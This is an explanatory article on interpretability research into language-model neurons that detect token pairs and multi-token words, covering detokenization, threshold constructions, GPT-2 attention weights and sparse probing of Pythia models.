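# Language-model neurons that detect token pairs and multi-token words

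## What are these neurons, and why would a language model need them?

Language models such as OpenAI's GPT-2 or Meta's Llama process text as a sequence of tokens, which are short strings from a fixed vocabulary, and at each token they compute the probability of every possible next token. Much of that computation happens in neurons, units that each turn a weighted sum of numbers into one output number. A neuron fires when its output is large. Some neurons fire on a particular short run of tokens. For example, one might fire on "security" when it comes right after "social", but barely fire on "security" elsewhere. Others fire on the last token of a word that is split into several tokens. Many of these neurons also fire on unrelated runs of tokens, which makes them hard to interpret. Most of the known examples are in the model's early layers, and the usual explanation is that they help reassemble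 units of meaning that were split into separate tokens.

### Tokens and words

Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokenizer splits it into tokens, each of which is a whole word or a fragment of one. The tokenizer's vocabulary is based on how common strings are, not on what they mean, and spaces and capital letters count as part of the string. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from the Pythia models, a family released openly by the research group EleutherAI. "Harvard" is a single token when it follows a space, but without the space it becomes "Har" and "vard". *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues) reports that a tokenizer can split "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern", so that neither "north" nor "east" is a token.

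A related problem arises with two-word expressions, even when the tokenizer leaves each word whole. "Social security" is two tokens, one per word, but together they name a system of state benefits, which nobody could work out from the separate meanings of "social" and "security". A run of consecutive tokens is called an n-gram, and a run of two is a bigram.

A model can effectively lose a word if it fails to combine the word's tokens. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (Busigin and Pinter, 2026) demonstrates this with the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. The word "advanced" is normally one token in that model, but Busigin and Pinter split it artificially in two ways. After "ad" plus "vanced", the model's predictions were close to those after the intact word, with continuations such as "technology". After "advance" plus "d", it predicted "raft" and "iet", which makes sense only if the final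 "d" is the start of a new word, "draft" or "diet".

### Where the neurons sit

All the models discussed here are transformers. A transformer keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, at every token position. In the Llama 2 model above, each vector has 4,096 entries. The vector starts out as the token's embedding, a learned representation of the token at that position. Each layer reads the vector and adds to it, and the running total is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model multiplies the total by an "unembedding" matrix to get one score per vocabulary token. Higher scores mean more probable next tokens.

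A layer has two parts. The first, attention, moves information between positions. At each position, several attention heads each take a weighted average of vectors computed from the current position and every earlier one, and the attention part adds their combined result to the residual stream. Without this step, the vector at "security" would contain nothing about the word before it. These models only attend backwards, so the vector at "social" cannot depend on what comes next. A detector for "social security" therefore has to fire on "security" or later.

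The second part is the MLP layer (for multi-layer perceptron, also called the feed-forward layer), and the neurons are in here. It treats each position separately. Leaving out the attention part, Gurnee and colleagues write its effect on the residual stream as

$$h^{(\ell)} = h^{(\ell-1)} + W_{\text{proj}}\,\sigma\!\left(W_{fc}\,\gamma\!\left(h^{(\ell-1)}\right) + b_{fc}\right) + b_{\text{proj}}$$

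Here $h^{(\ell-1)}$ and $h^{(\ell)}$ are the residual stream vectors at one position before and after layer $\ell$. The function $\gamma$ rescales a vector to a standard size. The matrix $W_{fc}$ and the vector $b_{fc}$ hold the input weights and biases of all the neurons in the layer. The activation function $\sigma$ acts on each neuron's value separately, and $W_{\text{proj}}$ and $b_{\text{proj}}$ turn the results into a vector of the same dimension as the residual stream.

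The formula is easier to read one neuron at a time. Neuron $i$ owns one row of $W_{fc}$, call it $w_i$, one bias $b_i$, and one column of $W_{\text{proj}}$, call it $v_i$. It computes

$$a_i = \sigma\!\left(w_i \cdot \gamma(h) + b_i\right)$$

and adds $a_i v_i$ to the residual stream. The input weights $w_i$ pick out a direction, and the dot product is large when the residual stream points that way. The bias sets how large it has to be: with a bias of −3, the weighted sum must exceed 3 before the total becomes positive. The number $a_i$ is the neuron's activation, and it is what researchers record when they ask whether a neuron fired. The output weights $v_i$ are fixed after training, so a neuron always writes along the same line and only the amount (and sometimes the sign) varies from token to token.

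The smallest Pythia model, with 70 million parameters, has about 12,000 neurons, and the 6.9-billion-parameter model has about 524,000. MLP layers account for roughly two thirds of all parameters.

In 2021 Mor Geva and colleagues proposed that MLP layers work as key-value memories, with the vectors that read as keys and the vectors that write as values. As Gurnee and colleagues summarize it, the keys respond to specific features of the input, and the layer then updates the probabilities of output tokens accordingly. On this account, a "social security" neuron would be an entry in a lookup table, with a key that matches the pair and a value that supplies its meaning. This interpretation has shaped much of the later work, although Busigin and Pinter dispute that models rebuild split words through a discrete lookup of this kind.

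### When is a neuron "off"?

The answer depends on the activation function, which differs between the major model families. Meta's OPT models use ReLU, the simplest, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A ReLU neuron that is off contributes exactly nothing, so a dead neuron can be defined unambiguously as one that never fires on a large and varied test corpus.

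Pythia and GPT-2 use GELU, a smoothed version of ReLU defined as $x\,\Phi(x)$, where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $x$. The output is practically zero for strongly negative inputs, but it dips below zero for mildly negative ones, reaching about −0.17 when the input is near −0.75. A neuron in that dip still adds a little of its output vector, with the sign reversed. "Off" therefore means "close to zero", and a researcher counting neurons that are off has to pick a threshold.

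Llama and many other recent models use gated neurons, and with these the word "off" gets slippery. A gated neuron has two sets of input weights, $w_{\text{gate}}$ and $w_{\text{in}}$. In the common SwiGLU version, it adds

$$\text{Swish}(w_{\text{gate}} \cdot x)\,(w_{\text{in}} \cdot x)\,w_{\text{out}}$$

to the residual stream, where $x$ is the layer's input and $\text{Swish}(z) = z/(1+e^{-z})$ is another smoothed ReLU. Each of the two dot products can be positive or negative, which gives four sign combinations, and the output can be a large number of either sign. Gerstner and Schütze (2026), in *GLUScope*, a tool for inspecting gated neurons, describe one in the last layer of the open model OLMo-7B whose output weights point towards the word "again". On a sample of about 20 million tokens, the gate was positive and the other input negative 67.7% of the time, so in most places the neuron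 pushed against "again". The combination that made sense to a human reader was a different one, with both inputs negative, which came up 17.34% of the time. Its strongest cases were often places where "again" was a plausible next word, such as after "once". Swish of a negative number is slightly negative, and multiplying it by a second negative number gives a positive result. So this neuron does its most readable work at moments when its gate looks shut. A search for the largest activations overall would have missed it.

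Most of the early studies of token-pair neurons looked at models without gates. Llama has gates, so those studies' counts of neurons that are on or off do not apply to it without a new definition of "on" and "off".

### Features and shared neurons

Researchers describe what a neuron responds to in terms of features, a word with no settled definition. Gurnee and colleagues use it to mean a property of the input that most humans would recognise. One example is that the current token is "security" and the previous one was "social".

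A feature may not correspond to a single neuron, since it could also be a direction in activation space that involves many neurons. But a match between features and neurons is plausible because the activation function acts on each neuron separately, which makes individual neurons special directions in that space. The individual entries of the residual stream are not special in this way, because one could rotate the residual stream, adjust the weights around it to compensate, and get the same model.

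Neurons are often polysemantic, meaning they fire for several unrelated features. *Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) mentions one that responds to cat heads, the fronts of cars, and paws.

Superposition means that a model represents more features than it has neurons or dimensions to hold them. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion bigrams (ordered pairs of tokens), and a model with 524,000 neurons would have to use superposition to represent even two million of them. Superposition causes interference, an error in which the presence of one feature partly registers as another because the two share neurons or directions. One neuron in the second layer of the smallest Pythia model fires on both "prime factors" and "International Coven", so its firing alone isn't enough to tell which of the two is in the text.

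Polysemanticity and superposition are different, though people often use the terms interchangeably. A neuron is polysemantic if it responds to more than one feature, which anyone can check by finding two unrelated inputs that make it fire. Superposition means that a layer or model represents more features than it has neurons, so checking for it requires some idea of how many features there are. If a layer represents many more features than it has neurons, the neurons must on average respond to more than one feature each, so superposition implies polysemanticity. But neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. Suppose a layer has two neurons and two features, A and B, where A drives both neurons to 1 and B drives only the first. The first neuron is polysemantic, but there are no more features than neurons, and a later layer can separate the features perfectly because the second neuron's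 activation gives A and the first minus the second gives B. Finding many unrelated inputs that make a neuron fire therefore doesn't establish superposition by itself.

### Where the detokenization idea came from

The idea that early layers undo the tokenizer's work got its name from the same 2022 paper by Elhage and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic. Detokenization was a by-product. The aim was to build models whose neurons are easier to understand, and to do this they replaced the usual activation function with one they called SoLU:

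$$\text{SoLU}(x) = x \cdot \text{softmax}(x)$$

Softmax turns a list of numbers into positive shares that sum to one, with most of the total going to the largest. Multiplying each activation by its share turns (4, 1, 4, 1) into roughly (2, 0, 2, 0). Four equal activations of 1 shrink to a quarter each, while a single 4 among zeros barely changes. A feature spread thinly over many neurons therefore shrinks much more than a feature held in one, which should push training towards one feature per neuron.

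"Softmax Linear Units" compared SoLU models of up to 64 layers and about 50 billion parameters with ordinary models in a blinded test. Raters, who were among the paper's authors, spent one to two minutes per neuron reading text snippets that activated it strongly. They marked a neuron as interpretable if a single rule covered at least 80% of its strongest firings. In models of up to 40 layers, SoLU raised the share of interpretable neurons from about 35% to about 60%. At 64 layers the gain was much smaller, from 33% to 42%.

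The detokenization neurons were found in a separate and much looser exploration of the larger SoLU models. In the early layers, many neurons seemed to respond to multi-token or compound words. One fired on "ing" when it completed "Trend|ing". *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025) reports another example from that work, "Libertarian", which was split into "Libert" and "arian". Some early neurons separated different uses of a single token. Three of them fired on "die", one each for German, Dutch and Afrikaans, and none of the three fired on the English word. Near the output, neurons did the reverse. One in a model's last layer fired on "st" and raised the probability of "rag", as needed to spell out "st|rag|glers" token by token. From this, Elhage and colleagues sketched a rough layout in which early layers "de-tokenize", middle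 layers handle more abstract concepts, and late layers "re-tokenize".

The evidence was decent for the existence of a few such neurons but thin for the general layout, as the paper acknowledges. The exploration made no attempt to be systematic, and it relied mostly on strongly activating examples, which reveal little about what a neuron does when it fires weakly. The authors later added a note that they had become more pessimistic about this way of judging neurons. SoLU on its own made models perform like ones 30–50% smaller, and the fix was an extra normalisation step that scales small activations back up. That step probably restored features that SoLU had suppressed and that were spread across neurons, so the easily interpreted neurons may have shown only part of what the layer was doing.

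All this evidence came from specially built models, which was its biggest limitation. In ordinary models, the same researchers had made almost no progress on early-layer neurons despite a lot of effort. A year later, Gurnee and colleagues searched the unmodified Pythia models and found neurons for compound words, though these neurons were heavily polysemantic.

Meanwhile, other researchers took up the hypothesis. Lad and colleagues (2024) made detokenization the first of their proposed "stages of inference." In *From Tokens to Words* (2024), Kaplan and colleagues tried to read whole words out of the model's internal state at a word's last token. They usually succeeded after three to five layers, though 23% of multi-token words never became readable there. This is much stronger evidence than the 2022 examples that models rebuild words. But the method reads the whole internal state at once,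 so it can't show whether one dedicated neuron rebuilds a word or a thousand shared ones do.

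## How can a single neuron recognise a pair of tokens?

In the simplest account, an attention head copies information about "social" to the position of "security". A neuron there adds up the evidence for both words and fires only if the total passes a threshold. The activation function is essential because it applies this threshold.

### One addition and one threshold

Information about "social" reaches "security" through a previous-token head, an attention head that attends mostly to the token just before the current one. The head multiplies the vector at "social" by its weight matrices and adds the result to the residual stream at "security". The multiplication turns the information into a new direction, so "social" as the previous token is represented differently from "social" as the current token. Without this difference, a neuron couldn't distinguish "social security" from "security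 social".

The neuron then takes the dot product of its input weights with this vector. The dot product of a sum is a sum of dot products, so the result has one part from the head's output, $x$, and one from the embedding of "security", $y$. Suppose that $x$ is 1 if the previous token is "social" and 0 otherwise, and $y$ is 1 if the current token is "security" and 0 otherwise. Gurnee and colleagues combine them with the formula $\text{ReLU}(x + y - 1)$, where the −1 is the neuron's bias.

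| Text | $x$ | $y$ | $x + y - 1$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "human rights" | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| "social media" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "national security" | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| "social security" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The neuron computes a logical AND. If the bias were zero, "social media" and "national security" would each produce an output of 1, half the output for "social security".

In a real model, $x$ and $y$ are never exactly 0 or 1. A head that puts 70% of its weight on "social" might produce an $x$ of about 0.7, and a word with a similar embedding, such as "societal", might produce 0.3. With a threshold of 1, "societal security" would make the neuron fire weakly. A threshold of 1.5 would prevent this and leave a margin of 0.5 on either side. The output for "social security" would drop to 0.5, but larger output weights could make up for that.

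Pythia and GPT-2 use GELU instead of ReLU, so the result is less tidy. $\text{GELU}(x + y - 1)$ is about −0.16 when neither token is present, 0 when one is, and 0.84 when both are. Gurnee and colleagues treat the two functions as essentially the same in this argument, which is reasonable if the weights are large. For example, $\text{GELU}(5(x + y - 1.5))$ gives 2.48 for the full pair and −0.02 for a single token.

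The single previous-token head is also a simplification. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) decomposes the weights of a small four-layer language model into simpler pieces, and treats previous-token attention in that model as a computation spread over several heads. This makes no difference to the neuron in principle, because the outputs of all the heads add up in the residual stream before the neuron reads it.

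### Why addition alone fails

The threshold is needed when the model has to recognise two unrelated pairs with the same score. For a single pair, a later layer with its own cut-off could use the sum $x + y$ without the threshold, since the full pair gives the highest value.

Suppose the score of an ordered pair is the sum of a part that depends only on the previous token and a part that depends only on the current one, so that $\text{score}(PQ) = f(P) + g(Q)$. Take any two pairs, AB and CD. Then

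$$\begin{aligned}
\text{score}(AB) + \text{score}(CD) &= f(A) + g(B) + f(C) + g(D) \\
&= \text{score}(AD) + \text{score}(CB)
\end{aligned}$$

Suppose that some cut-off $t$ accepts AB and CD and rejects the crossed pairs AD and CB. The two accepted scores are each above $t$, so their sum is more than $2t$. The two rejected scores are each at most $t$, so their sum is at most $2t$. But the two sums are equal, so no such cut-off exists. Whatever $f$, $g$ and $t$ are, an additive score that accepts "social security" and "prime factors" must also accept "social factors" or "prime security". "Social factors" is an ordinary phrase in writing about public health, so this mistake could occur in real text.

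Two neurons with separate thresholds solve the problem. One computes $\text{ReLU}(\text{social} + \text{security} - 1)$ and the other $\text{ReLU}(\text{prime} + \text{factors} - 1)$, where each word is 1 if its token is in the right place and 0 otherwise. The sum of the two outputs is 1 for each true pair and 0 for each crossed pair. The thresholds must come before the addition, because a threshold applied afterwards leads to the contradiction above. A single ReLU neuron has only one threshold, so if it fires on both true pairs, it must also fire on at least one crossed pair.

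The proof assumes that the two parts of the score are independent, and real transformers depart from this in two ways. First, the rescaling step before the MLP layer divides the whole vector by a number that depends on everything in it. This makes the score slightly non-additive, but it can't make a cut-off at zero work, because dividing by a positive number never changes a sign. Second, and more importantly, a head's attention to the previous token can depend on the current token. If a head attends to "social" more strongly from "security" than from "media", then $f$ depends on both tokens, and the attention layer has already partly recognised the pair.

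Gated neurons have another way to detect a pair, which doesn't require a bias. They multiply two readings of their input, and multiplication acts as an AND for zeros and ones. If the gate's reading $x$ is 1 when "social" is present and 0 when it isn't, and the other reading $y$ does the same for "security", then $\text{Swish}(x)\,y$ is about 0.73 when both tokens are present and exactly 0 otherwise. The formula for a gated neuron in *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (2025) contains no bias, and Kamoda and colleagues note that Llama 3 and Google's Gemma 2 leave biases out of their linear layers. So the argument that a pair detector needs a bias applies to GPT-2, Pythia and OPT, but a Llama neuron could detect a pair without one.

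### The first layer that can do it

Because the neuron depends on attention for half its evidence, the order of operations within a layer matters. GPT-2 runs attention first and gives the MLP the updated residual stream:

$$h' = h + \text{Attn}(h), \qquad h'' = h' + \text{MLP}(h')$$

Pythia runs the two in parallel, so that both read the same input:

$$h'' = h + \text{Attn}(h) + \text{MLP}(h)$$

In the first layer, $h$ is only the embedding of the current token. It doesn't include position information, which Pythia adds inside the attention computation. A neuron in Pythia's first MLP layer therefore receives the same input at every "security", whatever the previous word was. It can respond to single tokens but can't detect pairs such as "social security", so Gurnee and colleagues left this layer out of their search.

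In Pythia, the second layer (called layer 1 because researchers usually count from zero) is the first whose MLP can combine tokens, and it contains the neuron for "prime factors" and "International Coven". In GPT-2, the first layer's MLP can already detect pairs.

### Three tokens or more

The threshold construction extends to longer runs. For three tokens, the neuron computes $\text{ReLU}(x + y + z - 2)$, which is 1 if all three are present and 0 if any is missing. In *Transformers Can Represent n-gram Language Models* (Svete and Cotterell, 2024), a lemma covers the general case. For $m$ inputs that are each 0 or 1,

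$$\text{ReLU}\big(x_1 + x_2 + \dots + x_m - (m-1)\big)$$

is 1 exactly when all of them are 1. With $m-1$ of them present, the sum only equals the threshold, and the output is 0. "Northeastern", cut into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern", would need four inputs and a threshold of 3.

Long runs are harder to detect in one step, though. A missing token always lowers the total by 1, which is half the total for a run of two tokens but only a fifth for a run of five. In longer runs, small errors in the individual inputs can therefore more easily add up to a false alarm.

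Information about the earlier tokens, including their order, also has to reach the last position. If a single head averaged the two earlier tokens, the neuron would receive much the same input for either order. One option is to have several heads, one that attends one token back, another two tokens back and so on, each writing in its own direction. Another is to combine the tokens in stages over several layers. A neuron at "ort" could detect "n" plus "ort", and a head in the next layer could pass that result to "he". Busigin and Pinter found something closer to this staged version in words of up to six tokens, where the middle positions relayed information and the composition took place at the last one.

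### What GPT-2's attention weights contain

This design would work, but trained models may not use it. Kamoda and colleagues looked for part of it in the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 by examining the weights of the first attention layer. They could do most of this without running any text through the model, because the inputs to the first layer are embeddings, which can be looked up directly.

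For each pair of positions, an attention head computes a score that determines how strongly the current position $i$ attends to an earlier position $j$. A softmax then turns the scores into attention weights. In GPT-2, the vector at position $i$ is the sum of a token embedding $e_i$ and a learned position embedding $p_i$, divided by its standard deviation $\sigma_i$. Multiplying out the score gives six terms:

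$$\begin{aligned}
s_{ij} ={}& \underbrace{\frac{e_i W e_j^\top}{\sigma_i\sigma_j}}_{\text{token–token}}
+ \underbrace{\frac{p_i W p_j^\top}{\sigma_i\sigma_j}}_{\text{position–position}}
+ \underbrace{\frac{p_i W e_j^\top}{\sigma_i\sigma_j} + \frac{e_i W p_j^\top}{\sigma_i\sigma_j}}_{\text{mixed}} \\
&+ \underbrace{\frac{b\,e_j^\top}{\sigma_j}}_{\text{earlier token alone}}
+ \underbrace{\frac{b\,p_j^\top}{\sigma_j}}_{\text{earlier position alone}}
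\end{aligned}$$

The matrix $W$ and the vector $b$ come from the head's weights and biases. The token–token term is the most relevant here because it measures how strongly one token draws attention to another, regardless of their positions in the text.

To find high-scoring pairs, Kamoda and colleagues fixed the current token and ranked all 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary as possible earlier tokens. For "iens", the top two in head 7 were " sap" and "Al", which complete "sapiens" and "Aliens". For "tarian", "Liber" ranked first in head 4, as in "Libertarian". The pattern also holds for names made of whole words, such as those ending in " Jackson", for which the top three in head 7 were " Peter", " Jesse" and " Michael".

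Examples like these are easy to pick selectively, so Kamoda and colleagues also compared the rankings with how often each pair occurs in OpenWebText, a large collection of web pages. They measured agreement with AUROC, which is 1 if a ranking puts all the real pairs on top and 0.5 if it does no better than chance. Averaged over all current tokens, head 7 scored highest at 0.88, followed by heads 11 (0.81), 6 (0.79) and 0 (0.73). Four of the twelve heads scored below 0.5, with head 5 lowest at 0.29. Head 4 averaged only 0.69 despite ranking "Liber" first for "tarian", so one striking example is weak evidence of how a head behaves overall.

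Head 1 (0.40) instead has its highest token–token scores when the two tokens are identical. This does not help rebuild "sapiens", where "iens" has to attend to " sap" and not to another "iens".

These results are directly relevant to the additivity proof. Head 7 attends to " sap" more strongly from "iens" than it would if each token contributed separately, so GPT-2's attention layer seems to do part of the pair recognition before any neuron is involved. However, the AUROC measure doesn't show how much of this concerns words, because a head scores higher for favouring frequent pairs of any kind, including pairs such as "of the" that need no reassembly.

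An affinity between two tokens is only useful if the head also attends to the right position. Two of the other terms direct attention to nearby tokens. The term for the earlier position alone rises steadily through the text, so positions nearer the current token score higher. The position–position term rises and falls in waves but is also high for nearby positions. After the softmax, the two together concentrate attention on the nearest tokens and almost entirely flatten the waves. Kamoda and colleagues checked this prediction on real text, with the current token at position 500. Head 7 behaved much as predicted. Head 1 mostly attended to the current token itself, because its preference for identical tokens outweighed the effect of position.

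The term for the earlier token alone also mattered. In head 7, it had a correlation of −0.68 with how often a token occurs, so rare tokens draw more attention whatever comes after them. The two mixed terms contributed less.

This covers only the attention half of the construction. The scores determine where a head attends, but what it copies depends on other weight matrices, which Kamoda and colleagues didn't analyse. They also didn't examine any MLP neurons, so their results don't show that a neuron adds up the two pieces of evidence or applies a threshold. They note that the attention account is incomplete too. A word that is already a single token needs no rebuilding, so some mechanism should switch off the attention to its neighbours, but they didn't find one.

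It's also unclear how far the method applies beyond the first layer of GPT-2. The input to later layers includes everything the earlier layers added, so it no longer splits neatly into a token part and a position part. Models such as Llama 3 don't add position embeddings to the token embeddings, and without biases the last two terms disappear.

Reading the MLP's half from the weights is much easier without an activation function. *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024) examines bilinear layers, which multiply two linear functions of the input as gated neurons do, but without applying Swish to either. An earlier token, carried forward by a head, then interacts with the current token through a plain product, and researchers can read the strength of that interaction for any next token directly from the weights. In a small model, this method identified combinations that predict a closing quotation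 mark. It also gave high values to some strange token pairs, which the paper suggests may be noise. The method doesn't work for neurons in GPT-2 and Pythia because those models have activation functions, so researchers have to run text through them and record the neurons' activations.

### What transformers can represent in theory

Svete and Cotterell prove that a transformer can exactly reproduce any n-gram language model, a model in which the probability of the next token depends only on the previous $n-1$ tokens. In one version of the proof, $n-1$ heads each attend to a single earlier position and copy its token. An MLP then uses the threshold construction to identify the whole sequence of $n-1$ tokens, with one output entry for every possible sequence, and the final matrix looks up the right probabilities.

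The result doesn't show how trained models work, as Svete and Cotterell state. Their transformers use "hard" or "sparse" attention, which can ignore all but one position, whereas the softmax in ordinary models always gives every position some weight. With GPT-2's vocabulary and runs of two tokens, the construction's final vector would also need about 2.5 billion entries, one for each possible pair, while the vectors in the smallest GPT-2 have 768. The paper proves the same result in other ways too, for example with one head in each of $n-1$ layers, so even if a trained model behaved exactly like an n-gram model, the theorem wouldn't show which mechanism it was using.

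Training may not find suitable weights even when they exist. In *Can Transformers Learn n-gram Language Models?*, Svete, Borenstein and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on text from randomly generated n-gram models. When the next-token probabilities were arbitrary, the transformers did worse than a classic method that counts n-grams and adds a small constant to each count. When the probabilities came from a smaller set of shared parameters, the transformers beat even methods designed specifically for n-gram models.

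## What did sparse probing find about compound-word neurons?

Gurnee and colleagues studied the Pythia models with sparse probing, which searches a layer for the few neurons that best predict a chosen feature. They found many neurons that almost perfectly separate a compound such as "prime factors" from pairs that share only one of its words. On a wider range of text, the same neurons also fired on many unrelated sequences of tokens.

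### How a sparse probe works

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's internal activations. To build one that detects "social security", they run the language model on many short texts, some of which end in that phrase, and record the activation of every neuron in a layer at the last token. Training sets a weight for each neuron and leaves the language model unchanged. The probe then classifies a text as ending in "social security" if the weighted sum of its activations passes a cut-off.

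An ordinary probe can use every neuron in the layer, so a good score shows that the layer contains the information but not which neurons encode it. A k-sparse probe can use at most k neurons. With k = 1, the probe is a cut-off on one neuron's activation, and a good score means that this neuron alone is nearly enough to predict the feature.

The hard part is choosing the k neurons. Each layer of the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model has 8,192 neurons, which makes about 92 billion possible sets of three. Gurnee and colleagues compared several ways to choose. The simplest uses the mean difference, which scores each neuron by how much more it fires on texts with the feature than on texts without it:

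$$s_j = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{i \in P} a_{ij} - \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{i \in N} a_{ij}$$

Here $a_{ij}$ is the activation of neuron $j$ on text $i$, $P$ is the set of texts with the feature, and $N$ is the set without it. The k neurons with the highest scores go into the probe. This method is fast, but it scores each neuron separately, so it may pick two neurons that make the same mistakes.

Adaptive thresholding accounts for combinations of neurons. It trains a probe on a large set of neurons, keeps those with the largest weights, retrains on them, and repeats until only k are left. One run produces a probe for each size it reaches, which is convenient for comparing values of k.

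The most rigorous method, optimal sparse probing, uses an algorithm that can prove that no other set of k neurons would fit the training data better. This guarantee was limited in practice because the search considered only the 50 neurons with the largest mean differences in a layer and stopped after 60 seconds, a limit it often reached at larger values of k.

The choice of method made little difference to the F1 score, which is 1 for a perfect classifier. The scores here are averages over all the models and features in the study, not just compound words. With one neuron, the mean difference scored 0.832 and optimal sparse probing scored 0.831. With eight, they scored 0.890 and 0.902, but the mean difference took about 0.3 seconds and the optimal method took 53. One randomly chosen neuron scored 0.573 and eight scored 0.755, so a moderately good score is weak evidence that a neuron has anything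 special to do with a feature.

F1 combines two other measures. Precision is the share of the probe's "yes" answers that are correct, and recall is the share of true cases that it finds. With TP for true positives, FP for false positives and FN for false negatives,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

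F1 is low if either of the two is low. A probe that always answers "yes" has perfect recall but poor precision.

### The 21 compounds

Gurnee and colleagues chose the compounds from the thousand most common alphabetical bigrams in the test portion of the Pile, the text collection on which EleutherAI trained the Pythia models. They kept a bigram only if the first word preceded fewer than 30% of the occurrences of the second, and the second followed fewer than 30% of the occurrences of the first. This rules out pairs like "Los Angeles", where a neuron could recognise the whole name from "Angeles" alone.

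They hand-picked 21 of the remaining bigrams for having a meaning different from that of the separate words, including "social security", "prime factors", "blood pressure", "living room", "magnetic field", "credit card" and "side effects". Some of the others fit this criterion less well. A "federal government" is a government that is federal, and "mental health" means much what its two words suggest. The dataset is therefore a better test of whether neurons recognise common pairs than of whether they pick out pairs with a special meaning.

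For each compound XY, the design called for 10,000 sequences of 24 tokens each:

| Last two tokens | Example | Number of sequences |
|---|---|---|
| X then Y | "social security" | 2,000 |
| X then another word | "social media" | 4,000 |
| another word then Y | "national security" | 4,000 |

The finished dataset has 167,959 sequences, fewer than the 210,000 this design implies, so some compounds must have had fewer examples or shared examples with other compounds.

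Gurnee and colleagues ran seven Pythia models, ranging from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, on these sequences and trained probes on the last token's activations in each layer. They tested the probes on sequences held out from training.

A neuron that fires on every "security", whatever comes before it, would detect all 2,000 true cases but also fire on the 4,000 sequences with another first word. Its precision would be one third and its recall 1, giving an F1 of 0.5. A neuron that registers only whether the previous token was "social" would also score 0.5. To reach an F1 close to 1, a neuron has to respond to the combination, as the threshold construction does.

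### What the neurons fire on

For each compound, the probes found many neurons that could each separate it almost perfectly from the other sequences. In the early layers of the 1-billion-parameter model, one to five neurons usually scored notably higher than the rest, but the others in the top 50 also scored well. These results alone would suggest that Pythia had several dedicated detectors for each compound.

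Gurnee and colleagues then recorded the neurons' activations on a much larger and more varied body of text and found that they fired on a huge variety of unrelated n-grams. Their main example is 70M.L1.N111, which is neuron 111 in layer 1 of the 70-million-parameter Pythia model. It fires on both "prime factors" and "International Coven", as well as many other n-grams. The researchers also plotted examples from neuron 0 of layer 1 in every model they studied. Because that neuron was chosen arbitrarily, the mixture is probably not peculiar to the neurons that the probes selected.

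Researchers often interpret a neuron by looking at the 20 or so pieces of text on which it fires most strongly. For neuron 111, this would have been badly misleading, and the result would have depended on how much text they searched. The researchers first ran the neuron on 300 million tokens from the Pile's test set. On 10 billion tokens from the training set, 16 of the 20 strongest examples were the token "he" inside German words starting with "Schönhe", such as "Schönheit" (beauty). Someone who saw only those 20 examples might have concluded that the neuron detects a German word fragment and missed its response to "prime factors".

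A larger search can change the list this much because the list contains only the neuron's strongest activations, which can come from rare strings. A string that occurs once in every 100 million tokens appears about 3 times in 300 million tokens and about 100 times in 10 billion. It could therefore fill at most about three of the top 20 places in the smaller sample but all 20 in the larger one, even if the neuron fires far more often on other things.

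Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues had described the same kind of mistake in 2021 and called it an "interpretability illusion". They found that some neurons in BERT, an earlier language model from Google, looked interpretable only because of the dataset used.

A somewhat safer method is to average a neuron's activation over all occurrences of each token, which includes weak responses as well as the strongest. For a pair detector, the average has to be over pairs instead. A neuron that fires on "factors" only after "prime" would have a low average for "factors", because most occurrences follow other words.

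Anyone checking neuron 111 also needs the original release of Pythia, which Gurnee and colleagues used. EleutherAI has since updated Pythia, so the neuron with that number in a newer copy may respond to different text.

### Three shared neurons and "social security"

Although one shared neuron can't identify a pair by itself, several together can, provided that their other triggers differ.

The following numbers are made up to show the principle. All three neurons fire on "social security", and each also fires on something else.

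| Text ends in | Neuron A | Neuron B | Neuron C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "social security" | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| unrelated pair 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| unrelated pair 2 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| unrelated pair 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

None of the neurons reliably detects "social security" alone, since each fires more strongly on an unrelated pair. But a cut-off of 5 on the sum of their activations accepts only "social security". The scheme fails if an unrelated pair activates two of the neurons at once, since activations of 4 in neuron A and 3 in neuron B, for example, would total 7. It helps that only one bigram can end at each token, so activations from different bigrams never add up at the same position.

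Gurnee and colleagues found three real neurons, all in the same layer, that behave much like this. Each fired on "social security" and mostly did not fire on pairs with only one of the two words. Each also fired on many other inputs, some more strongly than on "social security". The sum of the three activations almost perfectly separated "social security" from all other token combinations in their text. The researchers also plotted activations for all 21 compounds in layers 1 to 3 of the 1-billion-parameter model.

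The researchers believed this was the first example of superposition among neurons in a real language model. Earlier evidence had come mostly from small artificial networks. The result makes it plausible that neurons shared by many features can still carry precise information, even when each neuron seems too muddled on its own to be useful to the model.

The separation covers only the combinations that occurred in the text the researchers examined. Neuron 111 had strong triggers that became dominant only in a much larger sample, and the same could happen to the sum of three neurons. The researchers also computed that sum themselves. A later neuron could do something similar, since it can read all three outputs from the residual stream, but the activations don't show whether any later neuron does so, or whether it weights the three equally.

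### Small models and large ones

Larger models have more neurons, so they might represent each compound more sparsely, using fewer neurons. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues trained probes on each model with k from 256 down to 1, took the F1 score from the best layer, and averaged the scores over the features in each category.

For compound words and parts of speech, the curves were about the same in small and large models. Programming languages and facts about people seemed to become more sparsely represented as models grew. For some of the simplest properties of text, the smallest models had the sparsest representations.

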